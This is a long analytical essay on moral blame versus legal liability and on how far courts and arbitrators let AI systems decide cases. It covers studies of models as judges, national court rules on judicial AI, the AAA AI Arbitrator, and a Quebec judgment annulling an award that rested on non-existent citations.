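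The most important difference between blaming machines and having machines blame people is whether the target can be harmed. Blaming someone who does not deserve it is normally unfair because blame harms her. Altehenger and Menges point out that this objection loses its force when the target is a machine that blame cannot harm, so they can be less concerned about blaming machines that may not be blameworthy. That reasoning does not extend to machines blaming people, because the objection still applies in full when the target is, for example, a nurse.

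Like Lenk, they accept that blaming a machine may let the people behind it off too easily. A machine that does the blaming could also protect people. For example, a manager who lets a program reproach the nurse never has to face her or hear what she thinks of the staff cuts.

Together, the functions give some reason to have machines point out faults and prompt people to discuss them. They give very little reason to have machines blame people, because saying "She was at fault" can provide most of the same benefits without blaming her.

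### Which of the three sentences survive?

Neither argument rules out an automated system saying "Her override contributed". Reckoning is enough to find a cause once people have settled which factors to consider, and stating a cause makes no demand on the nurse.

The sentence "She was at fault" is a harder case. If the capacity argument succeeds, a machine that writes it has not judged her, because it did not reach the verdict by appreciating moral reasons. But the sentence may still be true, and people can use it as evidence for their own judgement, much as a doctor uses a laboratory result. The case for using it this way is good when the code she is judged by is specific and the facts are clear, but weakens the more the standard depends on words like "compassion". The standing argument doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, because that doesn't depend on who says it.

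Both arguments count against a machine's saying "I blame you" to the nurse. According to the capacity argument, a machine can print these words, but if nothing matters to it, it has nothing to hold against her. According to the standing argument, it has no standing to address a moral demand to her if she cannot make demands of it in return. If Altehenger and her co-authors are right about caring, and some machine did care about what happened to the patient, the capacity argument would fail for that machine. The standing argument would still apply until people had found a way to make demands of the machine too.

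Using the word "you" does not by itself turn a finding into blame. An automated letter with the words "You were at fault" reports the same finding as before to a different reader. "We hold you responsible", on the hospital's notepaper, is blame even if a program drafted every word. But it is the hospital that blames the nurse, even though it had left the ward without a second nurse.

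## What do ethics and jurisprudence each contribute?

The hospital's letter blaming the nurse could be hypocritical and still be lawful. An employment tribunal would ask whether the hospital had reasonable grounds and followed a fair procedure, and might care little whether the managers were in a position to reproach anyone. The nurse's complaint about hypocrisy is a moral one, and even if she is right, it might not get her job back.

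When a nurse breaks a standard, ethics is concerned with what she deserves and whether the standard is justified. A rule that nurses must respond to every alarm within a minute can be clear and still be unfair on a ward with forty false alarms a night. Law determines who may decide her case, by what procedure and with what consequence. Jurisprudence explains what makes that decision law and what, if anything, justifies it. For instance, it has to explain why a regulator, but not a newspaper columnist, has the authority to end her career.

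In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that officials in any legal system share a practice of treating certain things as sources of law. He called the standard behind this practice the rule of recognition. The regulator's decision binds the nurse because a statute gives it that power, and the statute is law because officials accept what Parliament enacts. None of this implies that the decision is just. Hart was a legal positivist, which means he thought that whether a rule is law and whether it is a good rule are separate questions.

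Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, starts from a similar division in Kant. Legality concerns whether people's outward choices can coexist under a general law, and morality concerns their motives. Kant's merchant, who is honest only for the sake of business, has done all that the law wants from him. (The division isn't this clean in practice, because criminal courts often ask what someone intended.)

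### Liability without moral fault

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), Hart separated four uses of "responsible", all of which could come up in one conversation about the overdose. The nurse was responsible for the patients in her bay because that was her role. The wrong default was responsible for the overdose in the causal sense. The nurse is a responsible adult, with the capacity to understand and control what she does. And a court may hold the hospital responsible, meaning liable to pay or be punished. Hart also allowed for moral liability, which is liability to blame. Moral blame usually requires capacity and some connection with the harm, but the law often relaxes these conditions.

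Negligence is a mild example. A court compares the defendant with a reasonably competent person and doesn't lower the standard for people who can't meet it. In the English case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. The learner was doing her best, but the Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver. A court would probably likewise hold a nurse on her first night shift to the standard of a competent nurse.

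Strict liability doesn't require carelessness. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the Supreme Court of California held a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective power tool without proof of negligence. The court wanted the cost of such injuries to fall on manufacturers instead of on injured people who could not protect themselves. This is a moral reason about who should bear a loss, and a company can accept it without admitting that it deserves blame.

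Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them well. Under corporate liability, an organisation is responsible for its own conduct. Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation commits a crime if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of a duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Prosecutors don't have to show that any one manager was personally guilty.

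The law can also divide compensation among several parties, which may not be possible with blame. Lenk thinks a duty to compensate is easier to divide than moral responsibility. This fits the earlier finding that Shapley values are better suited to compensation payments than to moral judgments.

The less a legal question depends on fault, the less it matters whether the evaluator can appreciate moral reasons. A program that only has to determine whether a pump departed from its specification does not have to assess anyone's state of mind. Deciding that makers should pay regardless of fault did take moral judgement, but people made that decision before the case began.

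### What legal personhood would change

Courts can hold a hospital liable because the law treats it as a person. Fourie quotes a description of legal personhood as a "formal and neutral legal device" that enables something to hold rights and duties. Legal personhood differs from legal agency, which is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn is a legal person with almost no legal agency, since she can inherit a house but can't sell it.

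A legislature could make the pump's software a legal person, so that it could own an insurance fund and patients could sue it. The software would work as before, and its new status would be no evidence of whether it understands what an overdose is. Similarly, the newborn is a legal person, but nobody blames her for crying.

Corporations have been legal persons for centuries, but philosophers still disagree about whether they are moral agents. According to Fourie, Peter French argued that a company's decision procedures turn the intentions of its staff into an intention of its own. Manuel Velasquez replied that only people with minds have intentions, and that we merely treat companies as if they did. People can also be moral agents without having legal status, as those treated as property under slave codes were.

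Fourie thinks we should keep open the question of legal personhood for AI systems, because it may not always be possible to trace what they do to a particular person or company. Personhood carries the practical danger Lenk saw in blaming "the system". A maker could put its riskiest pumps under a legal person that owns nothing, and the patient would win in court but receive no money. Personhood also wouldn't make the software a judge, since the pump's maker is already a legal person and can't sit on the nurse's disciplinary panel.

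### The pump case, judged twice

The ethical questions about the maker, the nurse and the hospital differ from the legal ones. The right-hand column gives results that are possible in many legal systems, though the details vary.

| | What ethics asks | What the law might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Did anyone know about the wrong default, or fail to check when they should have? | Liable for a defective product, even if nobody was careless |
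| Nurse | What did she know, and could she have prevented the harm? | Negligent if she fell below the standard of a competent nurse |
| Hospital | Did the managers impose a risk on patients that they had no right to impose? | Liable as her employer, and perhaps for its own staffing decision |

Moral blame and legal liability differ most in the case of the pump's maker. If its engineers tested the pump thoroughly and missed a fault that almost anyone would have missed, they may deserve little or no blame, but the company could still have to pay for the whole injury.

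The gap is narrower for the nurse. A court would ask how a competent nurse would have reacted after forty false alarms. It would probably ignore that she had been up all day with a sick child, although a friend would consider this when deciding how much to blame her. She is also unlikely to pay anything herself, since her employer usually pays. Lenk and Maring mention that an organisation that has paid outsiders may have claims against its own members, but a hospital has a reason not to sue its nurses, because it would soon have trouble hiring others.

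Under vicarious liability, the hospital is liable as the nurse's employer only if she did something legally wrong, so the patient's lawyer has a reason to press the case against her even if he thinks the managers behaved much worse. If the court clears her, he has to prove that the staffing decision was negligent, which may be harder.

The law offers a possible solution to the earlier puzzle, in which the nurse and the hospital each escape blame because of the other's neglect. A court could treat both lapses as the hospital's, so that it can't excuse one by pointing to the other. Vicarious liability in effect puts the nurse and her employer in one group for compensation, a decision that Friedenberg and Halpern's method left to someone else. It doesn't settle how much of the blame is hers.

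### Hart and Dworkin on unclear cases

The legal rules discussed so far have been fairly clear. Hart's best-known example of an unclear rule is one that forbids vehicles in a park. It obviously excludes cars, but it may or may not exclude bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and Hart called this the open texture of rules.

Suppose the nursing code says that a nurse must "respond" to every alarm. Checking the dose counts as a response and walking away without looking doesn't, but it is less clear whether she has responded if she reads the message, decides it is another false alarm and silences it. Hart thought that better drafting could never remove all such doubts, because rule-makers can't foresee every situation and haven't decided what they would want in the ones they didn't foresee. In these cases the judge has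 discretion. She has to choose, a little as a legislator would, and should give reasons.

On this view, a machine could apply the law correctly in clear cases without any moral judgement, provided it uses words as competent speakers do. In doubtful cases there is no correct answer for it to find, so its accuracy matters less than who has the authority to choose. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports an experiment by Jonathan Choi in which models and people answered questions of ordinary meaning, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The answers of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, and a typical person's differed by 21 to 23 points. Consulting a model about a doubtful word is therefore roughly as good as consulting one stranger, which gives a court little reason to defer to the model.

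Broad standards such as "reasonable care" leave even more open to interpretation. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, sees promise in using models to estimate what ordinary people find reasonable, but warns that the models lean towards majority views and that social norms may change after training ends. If nurses everywhere began to ignore a badly designed alarm, a model trained earlier might still classify ignoring it as unreasonable.

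Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most important critic, denied that judges in hard cases are free to choose. He often discussed *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the property. The New York court refused to let him have it, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that the court was applying the law, because law includes such principles as well as rules. He held that principles have weight and can conflict, so a judge has to find the interpretation that fits past legal decisions and gives them the best moral justification.

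If Dworkin is right, there is nearly always a correct answer about whether the nurse "responded", and a machine could in theory find it. But the machine would need moral judgement, even in cases that look easy, as *Riggs* does if one reads only the will and the statute. Training on past decisions might teach a model which interpretations fit them, but not necessarily which one justifies them best. The capacity argument from the previous section would then apply to the ordinary work of courts.

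Hart's theory leaves more room for machine judges in clear cases. Under Dworkin's theory, even unclear cases have right answers, so a machine's judgment in them can be correct. Neither theory shows how often judges actually follow the rules.

### Precedent and sympathy

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which the judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy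 and didn't mention what the defendant was like.

Only about eight judges read each of the four versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. Still, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that, unlike the judges, 91 law students who decided the same case followed the precedent and were not clearly influenced by sympathy.

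Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o. Its decisions, like the students', depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. They tried to make it act more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

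Formalists think judges should apply the legal rules to the facts and set aside their feelings. They would consider this result good for GPT-4o and embarrassing for the judges. *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that judicial oaths require judges to set aside their feelings towards the people before them.

Legal realists think that rules alone don't explain what judges decide, and many of them don't think this is a bad thing. Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* recalls that Jerome Frank, a leading realist, asked in 1931 whether judges are human. Posner and Saran lean towards the realists. In a passage quoted in Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), they say that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided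 as students do, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o is a worse one.

I don't find the argument about students convincing. Students could be worse judges overall because they know less, manage a courtroom badly or misread witnesses, and still be better at ignoring whether they like a defendant. The formalists seem right about this case. Being likeable is not a reason to win an appeal, and if the judges had a good reason to treat the two defendants differently, at least some of them would probably have written it down. But GPT-4o's adherence to a weak precedent isn't obviously good judging either.

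The realists have a better argument in cases like *Riggs*, where the rule itself produces a terrible result. Even a judge who feels bound by the rules can do something about a bad one. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says she will "hold [her] nose" and follow binding law, but she may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, urge the higher court to reconsider, or warn the parties to settle. An experiment that records only whether a judge upheld or reversed a decision misses these responses.

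### Later experiments

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner reported another comparison, this time on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner suggested that models are formalists because they learn from the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges publish. This fits the war crimes experiment well, because a model that learns from judges' opinions has little chance to pick up sympathy if the opinions don't mention it.

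The claim that human judges are swayed by sympathy is less certain than the contrast suggests. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected them, and at best weak evidence that the law did. At least in this line of experiments, the claim depends heavily on one other study, which was small and used an unusual kind of case.

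*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) has the most useful result for the nurse. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking a model to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made it somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

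This makes it doubtful that models are formalists by nature, although the summary of *Judge AI* attributes GPT-4o's formalism to its architecture. They seem to adopt whichever approach the instructions name. A hospital administrator who begins a prompt with "apply the code" or "be fair" may therefore decide much of the nurse's case before the model has read it. On Hart's view, the model might still do well where the code is clear. On Dworkin's view, it is bad at law itself, because the law also requires weighing principles against the plain words of a rule.

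Models also don't reliably ignore irrelevant facts. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that five models favoured virtuous victims more than people do, but showed a slightly weaker halo effect, in which one good quality improves the impression of everything else. *LLMS on TRIAL* tested 16 models as judges on 177,100 case facts and found inconsistency and bias throughout. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), early impressions and the ideology in the assigned juror profiles influenced models playing jurors, and an emotional statement from the defendant could help or hurt the defendant's case. A nurse's moving story may therefore influence GPT-4o, even though it was indifferent in the war crimes appeal.

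Consistency is the strongest point in the models' favour. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately. But a program that always gave the average sentence would get a perfect score on this test, even if every judge had been too harsh. The result is better evidence that models can make sentences depend less on which judge hears the case.

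Applying a supplied rule is also easier than writing a sound judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. Judges who marked their written rulings found missing signatures, misplaced reasoning and citations of provisions that don't exist. One judge warned that such a ruling looks legitimate until it is read carefully. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but better prose makes the remaining ones harder to notice.

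### When law and ethics conflict

Lenk and Maring propose 15 priority rules for conflicts between responsibilities. According to the first few, basic legal and moral rights come first. One then looks for the solution that does the least damage, giving everyone's interests equal weight, and only after that considers benefits. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, one should look for a compromise that shares the burdens fairly.

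They use the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to show what can go wrong without such priorities. Engineers at the rocket manufacturer had warned that the seals could fail in the cold, and a senior colleague, Robert Lund, supported them. His superior told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave in, and seven astronauts died. The manager who cut the hospital's staff also put management concerns first.

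The rules are harder to apply to the nurse. The last rule puts practical humanity before abstract requirements, which would favour excusing a tired nurse who broke the code. But if a panel always excused such nurses, the code would become optional, and nurses who had followed it to their own disadvantage could fairly complain. Lenk and Maring say that all the rules hold only until a more important moral obligation overrides them. A program could easily store the ranking, but it would still have to recognise when to depart from it.

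None of the 15 rules directly specifies whether law or morality takes precedence. Lenk and Maring treat obeying the law as a kind of moral duty that other moral norms can override, so ethics seems to take precedence in their view. The best argument for this is that law can be terrible. American courts once issued legally binding rulings that returned escaped slaves to their owners, and someone who treats the law as the highest authority can't explain why those rulings were wrong. In the pump case, the law may set no minimum number of nurses for a night shift, and we can use ethics to explain why it should. Lenk and Maring similarly want professional codes of ethics to gain legal force, because they don't think appeals to individual conscience are enough.

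Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that decent people need law because they disagree about morals but still have to act together. One member of the nurse's panel may think exhaustion excuses almost everything, while another thinks it excuses nothing in a profession where exhaustion is normal. If each follows her own view, the nurse's career depends on who sits that day, and no nurse can know before a shift what the panel will expect of her. Joseph Raz adds that an authority's ruling is supposed to replace the reasons people were arguing about. A ruling would have little point if the losing side could ignore it whenever they still thought they were right.

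I think the argument from disagreement gives the nurse a reason to accept a suspension she thinks is unfair, at least if the system is reasonably just. It doesn't give her a reason to agree that she deserved it, or give anyone else a reason to stop criticising the code. A model that assists the panel should therefore answer separately whether she broke the code and whether it was fair to hold her to it. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that models can address either question when asked. The models did badly at weighing the two answers against each other, so the panel should do that itself.

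## What do courts and arbitrators let automated systems decide?

If the nurse's case reached a court, the judge could probably use a program to help, for example by transcribing the hearing or putting the pump's log, the rota and the witness statements in chronological order. None of the court rules below would let the program decide on its own whether the nurse was negligent, but they differ in how much of the work before that decision it may do. In private arbitration, a program may already write the whole first draft of the decision.

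### England and Wales

The senior judges of England and Wales set out their policy on 9 October 2026, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). AI is to support judicial decision-making, not replace it. The central rule, quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), is that no AI tool may decide a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.

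Within those limits, judges have been piloting tools that summarise, transcribe and redact material, build chronologies and analyse documents, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. They may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have no web access. A steering group under the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

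The policy says less about how a permitted task can affect a forbidden one. Whoever builds a chronology chooses which events the judge sees first, and perhaps which she sees at all. If a program left out the email in which the manager cut the night staff, the judge might never ask about the hospital's part in the overdose, even though the program had not displaced any of her reasoning. She can guard against this by checking the chronology against the whole file, but that takes much of the time the program was supposed to save.

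It is also unclear what counts as displacing a judge's reasoning. In 2023, Birss was the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT for part of a judgment. He said it did a task he was about to do himself, and that he knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version of it. The question is harder if a judge is undecided, asks a model for a draft, finds it persuasive and signs it. She has reviewed, verified and approved the draft. One could say that the model did her reasoning for her, or that the draft persuaded her as a good barrister's argument might have.

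The new position statement is for the senior judges and officials who introduce the tools. It complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which individual judges and their staff follow. The judiciary intends to keep reviewing its approach, and not every senior judge thinks the current one will last. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice, has said that the public will probably come to accept decisions made by AI.

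### Stricter and looser rules elsewhere

Quebec's courts are stricter. According to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, joint guidelines from 2026 let judges use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to find information in sources they specify, and for some administrative work. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or draft the parts of a decision that do so. Using AI to compile a chronology of disputed events, which judges in England may be testing, would probably break Quebec's rules.

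The Quebec courts reason that generative AI has neither judgment nor conscience and is not accountable to anyone. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, similarly says that it does not use AI for decisions or reasons because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process", in a passage quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. The courts in both places therefore rely on a short version of the capacity argument. If that argument failed for some future model, they would need another justification, such as AI's lack of accountability or the one a Quebec judge gave in the arbitration case described below.

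India's draft national rules, the Supreme Court's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), went out for public comment on 3 June. Chief Justice Surya Kant was still calling them a draft on 1 October, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). The rules followed a series of embarrassing incidents. In one, described in Mint's *What do the Supreme Court's draft AI rules mean*, a tax tribunal in Bengaluru withdrew an order in 2025 because it cited precedents that did not exist.

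The draft would cover every court and tribunal in India, and it encourages them to use AI for research, translation, transcription and summaries. Its main prohibition, quoted in ETV Bharat's *SC Releases Draft Regulations On Use Of AI In Courts* (2026), is that courts may not reach a judicial outcome "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone" or solely on the basis of AI-generated material. This wording would still let a program contribute a great deal to a decision. But courts could not use AI risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, or whether a witness is credible, even with a judge supervising.

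Mondaq's *Human Primacy In The Age Of Algorithms* describes two provisions that are in tension. One would prevent judges from excusing a wrong decision on the grounds that the system was opaque or had produced false information. The other would let court officers skip the usual verification if they recorded their reasons, and any overloaded court could truthfully cite a lack of time.

The Gujarat High Court in India has already gone further with a policy that bars AI from weighing evidence and drafting judgments, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*. A judge may still use AI to improve the language of a draft if the legal reasoning is her own.

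In the Philippines, AI output may not be the "sole, primary or determinative basis" of a decision, according to the Daily Tribune's *May AI decide a court case?* (2026). Judges must form their legal reasoning independently. Anyone who uses a tool must disclose which one, for what purpose and how far they relied on it, and must state that they have kept its output. Few of the other rules require that last statement, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to check what happened.

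In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on judicial AI. They bar AI from replacing a judge's decision, however far the technology advances, and allow judges to use its output only as reference. The same opinions encourage courts to use software that helps draft legal documents and that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. A judge whose superiors can see such a warning still decides the case, but has a personal reason to agree with the software. UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts, which are not binding, also treat AI as assistance for human judges.

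One way to compare the court rules is to ask how each would treat a judge who gives a model the whole file, reads the reasoned judgment it drafts, finds nothing wrong with it and signs it. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Rules | Limit on AI | May she sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Indian draft | No outcome by algorithm alone, or solely on AI-generated material | Perhaps, if her own review counts as a further basis |
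| England and Wales | Must not determine the outcome or displace judicial reasoning | Unclear, because it depends on what displacing means |
| Philippines | Not the sole, primary or determinative basis | No, since she did not form the reasoning independently |
| Quebec and Gujarat | Must not draft the reasoning | No |

### European law

The European Union has two relevant laws, and both are less absolute than people often assume.

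The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. Its entry for courts, as quoted in an article on the law-firm commentary site Mondaq, covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court.

High-risk uses are legal, and the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include automated judging. Most of the duties fall on the companies that provide the systems, and concern matters such as training data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. A court that uses such a system must carry out the human oversight measures its provider specifies. The statement that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity" comes from recital 61. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create a duty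 by itself.

The Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas if they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because they perform only a preparatory task. The provider of a program that summarises evidence would have an incentive to describe its task as preparatory. The duties for high-risk systems of this type were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

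Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If a hospital in the EU dismissed the nurse on a program's finding, without anyone reviewing her case, she could invoke this right. The pump's maker could not invoke it after losing a claim, because the GDPR protects people, not companies.

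Article 22 has three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when she has explicitly consented, and when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. So Article 22 doesn't stop a parliament from letting a program decide small claims. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still give her point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

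The reach of Article 22 depends heavily on the word "solely". In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it in deciding whether to lend, so a human signature does not always keep a decision outside Article 22. By the same reasoning, if a hospital's managers nearly always followed the program's recommendation, the recommendation might count as the decision about the nurse, though that would extend the ruling well beyond credit scores.

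### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

In arbitration, people agree to let a private person settle their dispute, and courts usually enforce the decision, called an award. Because the arbitrator's authority comes from this agreement, the parties may be able to accept more automation than a public court would allow.

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in 2025. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that it is available for construction disputes with two parties, no live witnesses and claims of up to $25,000. The overdose would be far outside its scope, so suppose instead that a builder rewired the alarms on the nurse's ward and claims his last $20,000, which the hospital won't pay because he finished late. The right-hand column places each step in one of the four tiers.

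| Step | What happens | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The builder and the hospital both opt in. If either declines, they get an ordinary arbitration. | None, but it gives the later verdict its authority |
| Case record | The builder uploads the contract, emails and invoices, and the program writes descriptions that he can edit. The hospital files its response. | Establishing causes |
| Appointment | The association assigns a human arbitrator after a check for conflicts of interest. Either party can object. | Giving a binding verdict |
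| AI summary | The program summarises the case. | Establishing causes |
| Comments | Both parties check the summary and can point out errors. The arbitrator reads it with their comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis. | Establishing causes, and choosing the questions for the next tier |
| AI legal analysis | The program applies the contract and the law to the facts. | Applying a standard |
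| Draft award | The program proposes a result and writes the reasons. | Applying a standard |
| Revision and signature | The arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the outcome, changes what he thinks is wrong, and signs. | Giving a binding verdict |

The program therefore carries out most of the first two tiers, and the human arbitrator gives the verdict. Andrew Barton, the association's vice president in charge of the system, told the law firm behind the Mondaq article that a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award".

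The parties' comments are probably a good safeguard, since the builder and the hospital know best what the emails were about. But they comment on the summary before the program applies the law, so if the program misreads the clause on late completion, only the arbitrator can notice before the award becomes final. The process, as the National Law Review and Mondaq describe it, doesn't require him to read the original exhibits.

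The program may end up setting some standards, although no step assigns it that task. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Suppose the builder's contract only required him to finish within a "reasonable" time. If past arbitrators were lenient with late builders, the program's drafts may be lenient too, even though neither party agreed to leniency and no arbitrator chose it in this case.

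The association's own early tests suggest savings of about 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, compared with ordinary documents-only construction arbitrations. It also projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75. That would save over 40 per cent of the time at the midpoints, well above the 20 to 25 per cent suggested by the tests. Perhaps the projection assumes that the process will improve with use.

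Both sets of figures come from the organisation that sells the service. Neither comes from decided cases, and no results from such cases appear to be public. It would be most useful to know how often the human arbitrator changes the outcome of a draft, and how often only its wording.

In March 2026 the association also announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's logic to give one party a confidential, non-binding prediction based on that party's own submissions. This is sensible if it persuades people with weak cases to settle, but it could also let the builder's lawyer try several versions of the story and submit the one that did best. Since rewording the same events changed many of the verdicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected, the association should test whether this tactic works on its own system.

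It is also unclear whether courts will enforce these awards. The New York Convention, the treaty that makes awards enforceable abroad, requires an award to be "made by arbitrators" and lets a country refuse one that violates its public policy. Consent and a human signature make a challenge less likely to succeed but do not rule it out. The association plans to extend the system to insurance disputes next and later to cross-border ones, where the treaty will matter more.

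### The award that a Quebec court annulled

In 2026, a Canadian judge annulled an arbitral award because he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to AI without telling anyone. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind. Three weeks after the judgment, in May, the National Law Review wrote that no court had yet evaluated whether an award from an AI-assisted process was enforceable. That may still be true of processes the parties have agreed to.

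The judgment is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care home claimed about $1.2 million from a public health authority, which refused the claim in November 2021. Their agreement gave the home's side 90 days to file a notice of disagreement, but it did not file one until August 2024. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

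The home and its association asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. One was that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the statutory time limits for bringing a claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court may not annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and in any case a requirement to give notice first is different from a time limit for suing. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice rule in a building contract.

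Their other argument was that the arbitrator had not followed the arbitration procedure, because he had delegated part of his decision to a generative AI tool. The Code of Civil Procedure does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. But it does allow annulment when the applicable procedure was not followed, if the breach is serious enough. So the judge had to show that writing the decision personally is part of the procedure, and he gave these reasons:

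- The parties choose their arbitrator, here from a list of ten, and are entitled to a decision from the person they chose.
- Writing reasons is a test of the decision. People who try to justify a first impression sometimes discover that it was wrong.
- An arbitrator's deliberations are confidential, so that the award reflects his opinion and nobody else's.
- The public has to be able to trust arbitration.

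An arbitrator may still use research assistants and clerks, get help with translation and citations, draw on the lawyers' written arguments and consult colleagues, as long as he remains responsible for the drafting and nobody else takes it over. The judge also did not object to reliable AI tools as such. The health authority cited earlier cases in which immigration officers had used a program called Chinook and courts had dismissed the challenges. The judge distinguished those cases because the evidence showed that the officers had made the decisions themselves. Chinook did not use AI and only displayed the applicants' information more conveniently.

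The care home's evidence was that the arbitrator had supported his legal reasoning with one article, three court decisions and one arbitral award, none of which existed. The case numbers he gave belonged to unrelated decisions. The health authority argued that expert evidence was needed to conclude that he had used AI. The judge replied that in a civil case it is enough that something is more likely than not. Because every authority supporting the award was fictitious, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result.

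He annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. He did not rule that the home's claim was on time. Real decisions uphold notice rules, and a new arbitrator could consider them and reach the same conclusion, so the annulled award may have been right about who should win. He annulled it because the parties had not received the procedure they agreed to, which included having someone check whether the law supported the result.

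The judgment also does not mean that every award with a false citation is void. The judge said the result might be different if an arbitrator had used AI only minimally, or on a less important point. He left open what should happen on an ordinary appeal, where a court can review the decision itself and might uphold it despite the breach.

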